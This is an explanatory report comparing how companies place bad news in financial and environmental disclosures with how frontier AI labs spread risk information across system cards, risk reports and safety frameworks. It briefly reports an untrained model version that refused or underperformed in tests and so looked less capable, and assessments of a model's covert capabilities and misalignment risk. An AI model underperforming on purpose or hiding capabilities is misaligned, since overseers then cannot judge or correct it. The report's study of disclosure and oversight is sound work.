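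They also compared the opening fifth of each release with the whole release, to see which companies put their good news first. The opening was more positive than the whole by 0.62 percentage points in profitable companies, and more negative by 0.08 points in companies that reported a loss. Companies that missed analysts' forecasts also put less of their good news first than companies that beat them. So by this measure, companies with worse results did less, on average, to hide bad news by placement. Companies also put more good news first when analysts were too pessimistic about the next quarter's earnings, so the order gave some information about future results.

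Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk also tested whether companies put more good news at the front when there were signs of a motive to mislead. They looked at four signs: a later restatement of earnings, earnings that barely met analysts' forecasts, earnings unusually far above forecasts, and language more positive than the company's circumstances justified. None was associated with more good news at the front. The only statistically significant result was that companies that barely met forecasts put less good news there.

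Investors did respond to the order of good and bad news. An increase of one standard deviation in how much good news came first was associated with a three-day return 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with 0.7 points for the same increase in the positive tone of the whole release. The shares rose by about another 0.2 points over the following months, whereas they should have fallen back if the order had fooled investors. This suggests that investors had paid too little attention to the order.

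This is careful work on a very large sample, but word counts are a crude measure. A release that describes a minor setback in ten negative words counts as more negative than one that mentions a federal investigation in two. The researchers also removed all tables, so they could not detect bad figures that appeared only in a table. Every release dates from after the adoption of Regulation G, an SEC rule that stops companies from giving their own version of profit more prominence than the official figure, so some of the loss-making companies may have been frank at the top because they had to be. Before the rule, according to Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk, Bowen and colleagues had found that companies emphasised whichever measure of earnings made them look better, though they also favoured measures that were more informative about the company's value.

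Headlines may differ from the rest of the release. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, counted the numbers in each headline, such as "earnings per share up 16.5%". Headlines with more numbers were followed by a stronger three-day return and a larger reversal over 60 days, according to the magazine CFO. The effect appeared when earnings beat forecasts, but not when they missed or barely met them. In a passage that the American Accounting Association quotes, the researchers say investors do not fully appreciate managers' "opportunistic incentive to highlight temporary good performance".

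The two studies therefore disagree on whether prices fall back later, which would be the best available sign that placement had misled anyone. Both can be right, because a headline number reaches people who read nothing else, while sentence order matters only to people who read at least some of the release, which averages 77 sentences. Huang and colleagues also found that firms exaggerated good news, which is not quite the same as hiding bad news.

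More recent evidence on formatting supports the view that firms hide bad news. A working study by Scott Asay and his research partners, summarised in Tippie College of Business' *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* (2025), compared press releases from companies whose results had changed markedly between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Companies with good news used headlines, bullet points and bold type to highlight their earnings and revenue. Companies with bad news wrote longer passages and used bullet points for things other than numbers.

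Within about a year, AT&T highlighted good results in one earnings release and played down bad results in another. Its release for a profitable period in 2023 had a headline full of figures, a subheading that praised the company's strategy, and plenty of bold type. In 2022, when it had a loss to report, the headline was "AT&T Reports Fourth Quarter and Full-Year Results". That release opened with subscriber growth and left the disappointing revenue and earnings until the bottom of the page. Comparing releases from the same company removes many of the differences that complicate other studies. Asay doubts that these tricks work for long, because analysts and journalists eventually find the numbers, and he doesn't consider the tricks inherently unethical.

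In accounting research, the closest thing to a list of dangers is the risk factors section of a company's annual report. Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026), in *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K*, tested whether investors can learn anything from a risk's position in that list. They chose two kinds of risk whose outcomes they could check later. Credit risk can end in a downgrade of the company's debt or in bankruptcy. Goodwill risk can end in a write-down in the company's accounts, if a business it bought turns out to be worth less than the company paid.

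Companies that put these risks nearer the top were more likely to suffer the corresponding harm. Position helped predict the harm even after the researchers controlled for the text and other common measures of risk, and it was more informative when uncertainty was high. Year-to-year changes in position were also informative. The SEC has considered making companies rank their risks by importance, and Chin and colleagues found that many in effect already do so without being required to.

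This is reassuring for readers of long risk sections, but it covers only two financial risks and may not hold for other kinds. Investors, lenders and auditors already watch a company's debt and acquisitions, so they would probably notice if it buried those risks. A company has more room to hide a risk that outsiders cannot measure. Companies may also have better reasons to be open about risks than about errors. A prominent warning helps a company defend itself if shareholders later complain that they weren't told, while a prominent admission of past mistakes gives them grounds to sue. This may partly explain why research on restatements reflects so much worse on companies than research on risk factors does.

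### Why hiding and informing are hard to tell apart

A company may put bad news at the end of a document because the news is minor or because the company wants nobody to see it. To tell which, a researcher has to know how important the news was. Researchers usually measure importance by how far the share price moved, but the placement may have affected that too. If a restatement in a footnote moves the price by only 1.5%, either the restatement was minor or investors missed it.

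Researchers have found several imperfect ways around this problem. They can measure importance directly, for example by the size of an accounting error, but this misses whatever the numbers do not capture. They can look at what happened later, as Chin and colleagues did with bankruptcies. Or, like Michels, they can find cases in which chance timing determines the placement. This last method gives the most convincing evidence of how placement affects readers, but it reveals nothing about managers' motives because they did not choose the placement.

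Averages can also miss a few companies that hide bad news when most are honest. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an accounting error to announce, and 300 of the errors are serious. All 700 companies with trivial errors use a footnote. Of the 300 with serious errors, 270 use the headline and 30 use a footnote. Every error in a headline is serious, and only about 4% of those in footnotes are, so a researcher who studied all 1,000 companies would rightly conclude that placement is informative, even though 30 of them hid a serious error.

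Those 30 companies also depend on the honesty of the others. Investors can sensibly skip footnotes when 96% of them are trivial. If 200 of the 300 companies with serious errors used footnotes, about 22% of the footnotes would be serious and investors would start reading them. Evidence that order usually informs readers therefore doesn't rule out that a particular company is hiding something, and it may even mean that hiding would work well. Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk similarly say of their own results that investors trust the order because managers have used it honestly, and that nobody knows whether investors would notice if managers stopped.

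### Four tests

The accounting studies suggest four questions to ask about any company, including an AI lab, that seems to have put bad news in an obscure place.

1. Does the company place bad news less prominently than good news of equal weight? The comparison needs a measure of weight that does not depend on placement, such as two scores from the same set of tests or a threshold that the company fixed in advance. It also needs all the comparable cases, and not only the ones that look bad. If the company puts its good results on page 150 as well, page 150 is just where it puts results.

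2. Is the pattern stronger where the company has more to lose? The best evidence is a change in the stakes while the news itself stays much the same, as when the Supreme Court altered what shareholders had to prove. Comparing different companies is weaker, because those with more to lose usually differ in other ways. Higher stakes can also make companies more open, as Marquis and Toffel found for polluting firms under scrutiny.

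3. Do readers in fact miss the news? Silence after an announcement is weak evidence, because unimportant news gets no reaction either. It is much more telling if people react later, when the same fact turns up somewhere more visible and nothing else has changed. For a company without a share price, the nearest equivalent is press coverage that starts only after someone has repeated the fact in public.

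4. Do law, audience or security explain the placement as well? An innocent explanation should fit the good news too. If a legal duty sends test results to a technical document, it should send the good ones there along with the bad, so it cannot explain why only the good ones also appear in the announcement. A difference in audience can explain why a document for engineers has more detail than one for customers, but not why the customers get only the reassuring half. Security is a good reason to withhold a dangerous detail. It is a poor reason to publish the detail on page 150, where anyone who wanted to misuse it could still find it.

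## Do companies say different things in different documents?

Most of the accounting studies compare positions within one document or one kind of announcement. Environmental reporting is a closer precedent for AI labs, because a company may describe the same pollution in its annual report, its sustainability report and a questionnaire for investors. These documents often differ, though much of the difference has innocent causes.

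### When half the truth pays

Lyon and Maxwell built an economic model to work out when a company gains from greenwash. The company has two activities, each of which turns out clean or dirty. Its managers may or may not learn the outcomes before they report. They want the highest possible share price, and they can withhold what they know but can't lie. If they announce that one activity was clean and say nothing about the other, an activist investigates. If the activist can prove the managers knew the other activity was dirty, the activist runs a campaign that costs the company money.

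In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes only companies that selectively disclose their successes and omit their failures. It leaves alone companies that admit a failure or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell based this rule on real campaigns. At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which often advertised its efforts against global warming. Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention.

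In a hypothetical example, managers know of one success and one failure. A clean activity is worth $100 million and a dirty one is worth nothing, and managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome in time. Investors expect a company to succeed 80% of the time if it has a good reputation and 30% if it has a bad one. The expected penalty is either zero or $100 million, and the latter could come from a 50% chance of a campaign that costs $200 million. The table shows what the two activities are worth to the company under the model, in millions of dollars, after any expected penalty.

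| Reputation | Expected penalty | Announce only the success | Admit both outcomes | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 167 | 100 | 133 |
| Good | 100 | 80 | 100 | 127 |
| Bad | 0 | 118 | 100 | 35 |
| Bad | 100 | 30 | 100 | 35 |

Without a penalty, both companies announce only the success, because, as in Dye's model, investors can't tell how much the managers know. The penalty stops both from doing this. The company with the bad reputation then discloses everything, because investors already expected failures and the success is good news. The company with the good reputation says nothing, because investors will think better of it if it stays silent than if it admits a failure. Pressure on greenwashers can therefore reduce total disclosure.

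But if investors knew that the well-regarded company had a 90% chance of learning each outcome, they would value its silence at only about $57 million, and it would admit both outcomes. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which make managers better informed about their companies' pollution.

The activist also has to investigate at the time of the report, because later evidence that an activity was dirty does not prove that the managers knew it was dirty when they kept quiet.

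The model is about withholding and has no room for placement. Everything the company discloses reaches every investor, whichever document it is in.

### How much of the harm companies report

Marquis and Toffel measured selective disclosure by comparing the number of environmental effects a company reported with the share of its damage that those effects caused:

Score = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage that those indicators represent

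In their example, a railway produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, because some of the worst are among the five it leaves out. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30, and a positive score means the railway looks more open than it is. A company that reported only its worst pollutants would have a negative score.

The data came from Trucost, a research firm. Trucost estimated each company's damage from its revenue in different industries and the cost of each pollutant to society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The sample had 15,037 yearly observations between 2004 and 2007. The average score was −0.10, so companies leaned slightly towards reporting their more harmful effects.

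Companies whose environmental damage was one standard deviation higher had scores about 0.10 lower, or nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) explain in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* that heavy polluters may have the most to gain from greenwash, but regulators and campaigners watch them more closely and are more likely to catch them.

Two measures of scrutiny, the number of environmental groups in a company's home country and the strength of civil liberties there, had no clear effect on companies in general but were associated with lower scores among the heavier polluters. Exposure to foreign expectations had a broader effect. Companies with a foreign stock exchange listing averaged −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the others. Scores were also lower in countries with closer ties to the rest of the world, though this result was not statistically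 significant under one alternative method.

Heavy polluters may also score well simply because one figure can cover most of their damage. A steelmaker, for example, can do this by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions, which it may have had to calculate anyway under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Marquis and Toffel controlled for broad industry and for the treaty, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. They also acknowledge that they could not observe companies' motives and that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent.

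The score's main limitation for studying placement is that it pools everything a company publishes, including annual reports, regulatory filings and its website. A company could mention its worst pollutant only in an obscure filing, boast about its record on the others everywhere else, and still get full credit.

### Annual reports, sustainability reports and questionnaires

Other researchers have compared the documents directly, looking for inconsistencies. For example, a carmaker's sustainability report may describe a coming ban on petrol engines. If the ban will shorten the useful life of the carmaker's engine plants, its accounts should explain that too, and perhaps give the plants a lower value.

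IAS Plus' *Carbon Tracker publishes a report on a study of climate risks* (2021) summarises a study by the think tank Carbon Tracker of 107 listed companies. The study found inconsistencies between the narrative at the front of annual reports and the accounts at the back. More than 70% of the companies did not disclose the effects of climate risk in their 2020 financial statements or explain why these might not matter. For 80%, there was no evidence that the auditor had assessed climate risk.

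Müller, Ormazabal and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Climate disclosure in financial statements*, using companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index from 2018 to 2023. They counted climate terms such as "emissions" and used a language model to identify paragraphs about climate. In the audited accounts, the average number of terms rose from 4 to 21 and the number of paragraphs from 15 to 29. Growth was fastest after the European Union's securities regulator made the subject an enforcement priority. Companies still wrote roughly ten times as much about climate outside the accounts, in sustainability reports and the rest of the annual report.

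The accounts concentrated on specific risks, while the other material had more about opportunities and commitments. Companies more exposed to climate change wrote more about it in their accounts. This link was weaker in the other material, where even companies with little exposure wrote a lot, so the length of a sustainability report is a poor guide to how exposed the company is.

The same researchers then traced individual topics from one document to the other. In *Why the financial statements are not supposed to say everything about climate*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, they report that many topics in the wider reporting do not appear in the accounts. But much of the gap disappears once they allow for topics that have no monetary value, concern only the future or do not meet the accounting rules for inclusion. This makes Carbon Tracker's result less damning,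 because some of the omissions it counted may have been correct accounting, although its 70% figure already leaves out companies that indicated why climate effects might not be significant.

Two documents can reasonably emphasise different things, but different figures for the same emissions are harder to explain. Many companies report emissions both in their own reports and to CDP, which collects environmental data through a questionnaire. Clarity AI's *1 in 5 companies have disparities between CDP GHG emissions reporting* compared the two for 859 companies that answered the 2022 questionnaire, using 1,473 figures. A fifth of the companies gave different numbers. The share was the same for direct emissions and for emissions from the energy companies buy.

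Clarity AI sells sustainability data, so it has an interest in showing that the raw figures are unreliable. A mismatch also doesn't show which figure is right, and many mismatches may be due to carelessness. Demers and Metzner, in *TCFD Climate Risk Disclosures*, manually checked companies' estimates of the financial impact of climate change in the CDP database and found it "strewn with errors". Those estimates are separate from the emissions figures but come from the same questionnaire. To show that the mismatches favour the company, a researcher would have to find that the lower figure usually appears where more people will see it.

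### The SEC asks about the gap

American regulators raised the issue with companies in September 2021. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote to dozens of companies about climate disclosures in their annual filings, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. By then, more than 90% of S&P 500 companies were publishing a separate corporate social responsibility report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Highlighting the Need to Consider Climate Change Disclosures in SEC Filings*.

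The SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Climate Change Disclosures* (2021) begins by noting that the company gave "more expansive disclosure" in its responsibility report than in its SEC filings, and asks whether and how it considered providing the same type of disclosure in both. SEC staff then ask about subjects including new climate laws, lawsuits, the cost of compliance, damage from severe weather and purchases of carbon credits.

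The letter asked companies questions without accusing them of anything. Most of its requests cover only material effects, and it invites a company that thinks a comment doesn't apply to explain why. A company could therefore answer that its responsibility report covers many things a reasonable investor would not weigh. The staff also state that their guidance has no legal force and creates no new duties, but they point to an existing rule under which a company must add any material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading readers.

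The staff compared two documents and asked about the difference, which is not possible with Marquis and Toffel's score. They needed no inside information because both documents were public.

### Bundled news and distracting press releases

A company can also use one announcement to soften or distract from another. Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, examined Form 8-K filings from 2005 to 2013 that were not about earnings. Some combined news the company had to report with news it chose to add. Among such filings with bad compulsory news, 48.2% of those from public companies included good voluntary news, compared with 43.8% of those from companies without publicly traded shares. The gap is small, but it suggests that pressure from the stock market encourages companies to bundle good news with bad. Public companies also tended to file bad news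 after trading hours, but investors' reactions were not measurably weaker than at other times.

*How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (Rawson, Twedt and Watkins, 2022) examines 8-K filings and the press releases issued alongside them. A large share of the releases were about something other than the event in the filing, although researchers had generally assumed that the two matched. The sample contained close to 50,000 filings from 2005 to 2018, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings*. Companies with bad news in the filing were 7% more likely than others to issue a press release with unrelated good news, according to the University of Arkansas' *Firms Issue Unrelated News When SEC Disclosure Is Bad News*.

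The difference is modest, and companies have ordinary reasons to announce two things on one day. Two other results make distraction a more plausible explanation. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, share prices reacted more slowly to the bad news when an unrelated release accompanied it. The pattern was also stronger when managers had more to gain from a delay, such as shortly before insiders sold shares.

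Rawson and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that some companies use one document to draw attention away from bad news in a filing. This is not evidence of fragmentation, because a reader can still find all the bad news in the filing alone.

There is little direct evidence on fragmentation. A company can move a fact into an exhibit attached to its filing, or incorporate a statement by reference, so that the filing adopts text from another document that the reader then has to open. Both make the filing more work to read, but none of these studies tests whether companies do this more often with bad news. On timing, *A Growing Disparity in Earnings Disclosure Mechanisms* (2018) documents that American companies increasingly delay their earnings announcement until the day they file the annual report. Releasing two documents on one day could overload readers or save them a second search,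 so this trend doesn't settle the question either.

### Innocent reasons for the differences

A company's documents should differ when they serve different purposes. A securities filing has to cover what matters to investors, while a sustainability report also addresses customers, employees and campaigners, who may care about a polluted river even if it will never affect profits. Accounts are narrower still, because an item has to meet the rules for inclusion and normally needs a monetary value.

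Legal liability also makes companies more careful in some documents than in others. Müller and colleagues suggest that American companies may write less about climate in their accounts than European ones partly because their shareholders are more likely to sue. Lawyers may advise a company to keep an uncertain forecast out of a filing even if its managers are happy to discuss it elsewhere.

When separate teams write a company's documents, the documents can differ without anyone intending it. Müller and colleagues found that companies with a separate sustainability report disclosed less about climate in their accounts, which may be because the people who write the two documents don't work together closely.

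Companies may even understate their environmental achievements, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash". Environmental programmes cost money, so a company might advertise them to customers but deliberately leave them out of documents for investors who would object to the expense.

These reasons explain well why a distant climate target is missing from the accounts, but not why sustainability reports, which have far more room and fewer restrictions, favour opportunities and commitments over risks to the extent they do. A member of the public who reads only the sustainability report will probably get a more favourable impression than an investor who reads the notes to the accounts. Most of the companies may simply be writing for readers who like good news, but they are still disclosing selectively.

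### What carries over to AI labs

Tracing topics across documents should work for AI labs with little change. A researcher can take each risk in a system card, check whether the launch announcement mentions it, and, if not, ask whether the lab had a good reason to leave it out. ECGI suggests that the same logic should apply to AI risk in companies' financial reporting.

Marquis and Toffel's score is harder to apply to AI labs. Suppose a lab runs ten safety tests and announces nine of the results, leaving out the one that crossed a danger threshold. If all ten tests count equally, the announcement covers 90% of the tests and 90% of the risk, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If the missing result matters as much as the other nine together, the announcement covers only 50% of the risk and the score is 0.40. Trucost could weight pollutants by published estimates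 of the damage they do. Nobody has comparable estimates for help with a biological weapon or a model that deceives its testers, so the score would depend on the researcher's own weights.

Lyon and Maxwell's warning about silence also applies to labs, particularly where disclosure is voluntary. If critics attack a lab for a partial account but ignore one that publishes nothing, they give labs a reason to publish less. Even if a lab has publicly committed to particular tests, critics still need evidence of what it knew at the time, and an accident a year later would not show that.

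The biggest difference is in how the documents are checked. Auditors examine a company's accounts, and European companies' climate disclosures followed their actual exposure more closely in the audited accounts than elsewhere. Companies that wrote more about climate in their accounts also made fewer vague promises in their other reports, although Müller and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. Carbon Tracker's findings show that auditing does not guarantee reliable disclosure, but most AI safety documents have no equivalent check.

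Financial filings also have fixed formats. Researchers can compare tens of thousands of 8-Ks because each kind of event has its own numbered item. Labs choose how to organise most of their safety documents and which tests to include, so a missing result may only mean that the lab changed its format.

Finally, Rawson and colleagues could detect distraction because share prices moved more slowly. A privately owned lab has no public share price, so this method can't detect whether readers of its safety documents were distracted. A stock market listing would only partly solve this, because a share price reflects expected profits and may barely move on news of a danger that falls mainly on people outside the company.

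## How do frontier AI labs divide risk information among documents?

The largest labs mostly put a model's test results in its system card and the thresholds for interpreting them in a safety framework. There is no standard place for incidents, outside reviews or the risk from models used internally, so a reader has to learn where each lab reports them.

The table shows where to look for each lab's risk information. Anthropic's column is based on the company's own documents from July to September 2026, and the other columns are based on two independent reviews. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of one model from each lab in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, also sent the companies a survey and published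 their answers. A dash means that neither review names a place to look, though the lab may still publish the information.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | System card, risk report | GPT-5 system card | Gemini 3 model card | Grok 4.1 model card | Llama 4 model card |
| Thresholds | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework |
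| Safeguards | System card, risk report | GPT-5 system card | – | Grok 4.1 model card | Llama 4 model card |
| Risk from internal use | Risk report, system card, survey answers | Survey answers | Safety framework, survey answers | – | Survey answers |
| Outside reviews | System card, reviewers' own websites, survey answers | GPT-5 system card, survey answers | Survey answers | – | Survey answers |
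| Incidents | System card, risk report | Reports on malicious use | – | – | – |

Some risk information is in survey answers, where few people would think to look. To fill gaps in what companies had published, the institute asked them three questions about internal use and six about outside testing before release, and printed the replies in an appendix to its ratings. xAI, now part of SpaceX, did not reply.

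Even readers who find the right document may not learn much from it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no test data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so someone who reads both of xAI's documents still can't use one to interpret the other.

### Why did Anthropic judge Claude Fable 5.1 safe to release?

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card covering two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. In the opening summary of the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that safeguards keep this risk low. It judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and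 that the model is much less capable than Anthropic's own researchers. It also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as low.

The number of other documents a reader needs to check this answer depends on the risk. For new biological weapons, the card has nearly everything needed. Anthropic restates the threshold there, which a model crosses if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it made mistakes that took expertise to notice.

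The risk from known weapons is harder to check. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold, so the decision to release it depends on how well the safeguards work. The card lists these, including real-time classifiers and a reward programme for people who find weaknesses. In its summary of the findings, Anthropic calls the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible" and refers readers to its latest risk report for the reasons. In that report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in a classifier and said the gap had led it to revise its rating for known weapons retroactively.

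The case on misalignment depends even more on the risk report, where Anthropic devotes about 60 pages to an argument with eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The system card has about three pages on how the new model changes that argument. Anthropic explains there why it still considers the risk low, even though Mythos 5.1 has somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. These pages are hard to assess without knowing the August argument.

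None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers manipulation, so the reader needs another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations. A version of the model trained without safeguards scored within the range associated with that framework's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and uses simulated people instead of real ones.

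A reader can find the short answer in one document but needs at least four to check it: the system card, the scaling policy, the compliance framework and the August risk report. Judging the tests themselves requires a fifth. Anthropic says it described the automated tests for known biological weapons in detail in earlier cards. It also refers readers to the Mythos 5 card for a discussion of a testing problem, in which the version without safeguards sometimes refused tasks or underperformed and so could have looked less capable than it was. The new card and the risk report alone total about 400 pages.

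Anthropic's card links to the other four documents, usually on the page that relies on them. But the August report covers the company's models only up to July 15, so someone who starts there will not learn about Fable 5.1. This is close to the earlier example in which only one of four documents links to the rest, and a reader had about a 21% chance of finding everything.

Some references are also imprecise. The passage on known weapons in the Fable 5.1 system card refers to the August report as a whole, whereas Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 directed readers to a numbered section of that model's system card.

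### What Anthropic redacts, and what nobody can look up

The public version of the August report is redacted. Anthropic's scaling policy allows redactions for trade secrets, public safety, legal compliance and privacy, and Anthropic warns in it that its explanations will often be "very high-level". At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

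Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public. Anthropic says in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It showed all the removed text to METR and to an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its conclusions on its website in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and tried to mark where they depended on evidence the public cannot see.

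Under its scaling policy, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The company's oversight trust can also ask for a review. In the system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold, so the requirement does not apply. A reader needs both documents to see that this judgement also decides whether an outside review is compulsory. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says the findings were consistent with its own.

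The definition matters for Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed the company's decision that this model was also below the threshold for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to help double the pace of AI progress. A footnote in the scaling policy defines this as twice as much progress in a year, which is different from making researchers twice as productive, so whether 1.9 is close to the threshold depends on what METR measured. The estimate, the definition and the decision are in three separate documents.

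Some of the information readers might look for does not exist. After going through the biology results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the company collects evidence and then makes a judgement, so even a reader with every document open can't work out in advance what it will decide.

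Professional readers can also misread what a report does disclose. Anthropic's August report covers four threat models, two for chemical and biological weapons and two for autonomous AI, and Anthropic numbers each pair 1 and 2. On the day the report came out, SiliconANGLE wrote that it covers two categories of risk, "Threat Model 1" for catastrophic harms such as biological weapons and "Threat Model 2" for smaller hazards. But the second autonomy model covers a large hazard, AI that could upset the global balance of power. This is only one article, and confusing labels probably had more to do with the mistake than where the information was placed.

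### What the audits measure

Several organisations have compared what the labs publish. The table gives their results for the five labs.

| Lab | Safety framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Information sharing, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | B− |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ |
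| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | B− |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, produced the first set of scores. Its researchers assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Companies lost marks for vague wording such as "we may consider".

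The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can therefore score well for setting a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of the technology company G42, which came third with 24%.

SaferAI deliberately left system cards out of its later assessment, though it had included them in its first, in 2024. It reasoned that frameworks are lasting commitments, while a card may describe something a company did only once. Companies also vary a lot in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. But leaving documents out can mean missing practices that the frameworks don't mention. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in a 2022 research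 paper. SaferAI's researchers said that if the practice did not appear in the current framework, they could not tell whether the company still followed it.

A company's safety ranking can depend on which documents it covers. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind when only frameworks count, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers system cards and safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, since a company may write a relatively specific policy and do little else. An investor or journalist who relies on one document could misjudge which company is more careful.

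The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute warns that it cannot verify what companies say, and that a company with poor practices is hard to distinguish from one that does not describe its practices.

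Even the index's grades for information sharing do not measure whether a reader could find the information. Five of the ten indicators in that area record whether a company signed a pledge, filed a voluntary report or answered the institute's survey. Others check whether it publishes particular material, such as the standing instructions it gives its models. The institute's staff also collected the evidence into grading sheets before the experts saw it. This is a sensible way to grade safety practices, but it meant the experts did not have to search for the facts themselves.

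Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limitation. Mamirov and colleagues point out that its May 2024 edition used information that developers supplied directly. It can therefore show how much a company will disclose when researchers ask, which may be more than an ordinary reader would find.

*AI Transparency Atlas* comes closest to measuring how easy information is to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section headings in the five labs' documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. This makes it difficult to search for the same fact across many models. But only five of the documents come from frontier labs, so the count is mainly evidence about Hugging Face.

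They also built software that searched the public web for information on each topic, such as resistance to attempts to get round safeguards, and passed what it found to three language models. These voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Testing 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

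By this measure, xAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each covered about 80% of what Mamirov and colleagues looked for. But the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F, and SaferAI gave it 16%. xAI gets credit in the automated search for discussing a topic at all, while the other two ratings depend on how much it has done or promised. The search results warrant caution because the paper's text refers to 23 subsections but its scoring table lists 36, and an "absent" verdict may only mean that the search failed.

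A good score also means only that software found the pieces somewhere on the web. A person who opens one document may still miss most of them. None of these audits measured this directly. Researchers could do so by giving people a question like the one about Fable 5.1 and recording which documents they open, how long they take and whether they answer correctly.

### Reasons for dividing the documents

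Anthropic explains the division mainly by timing. It says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it does not publish a risk report with every new model because the report is "comprehensive rather than model-specific". The policy changes on a third schedule, with five versions between late February and early July 2026. Timing is a good reason to separate the documents, because Anthropic released at least three models between late July and early November, and repeating a 60-page argument in every card would have made it harder to see what was new. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, now concentrates on the changes. The division suits readers like him much better than first-time readers.

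Separate publication schedules can also leave a system card out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, supports its judgement of that model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic's August risk report raised the rating for this kind of risk to "low". Readers of the July card need the August report to know that the comparison has changed.

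The schedule also explains why Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap in the August report rather than in a system card. In its scaling policy, the company promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". Anthropic adopted this version of the policy before it published the August report, so it did not invent the rule to keep that lapse out of a system card. But readers may have to wait up to six months for the next report. The policy is less specific about where Anthropic should disclose some other facts. If the company releases a much more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the risks unless it has already covered them in a risk report, a system card or some "other public artifact".

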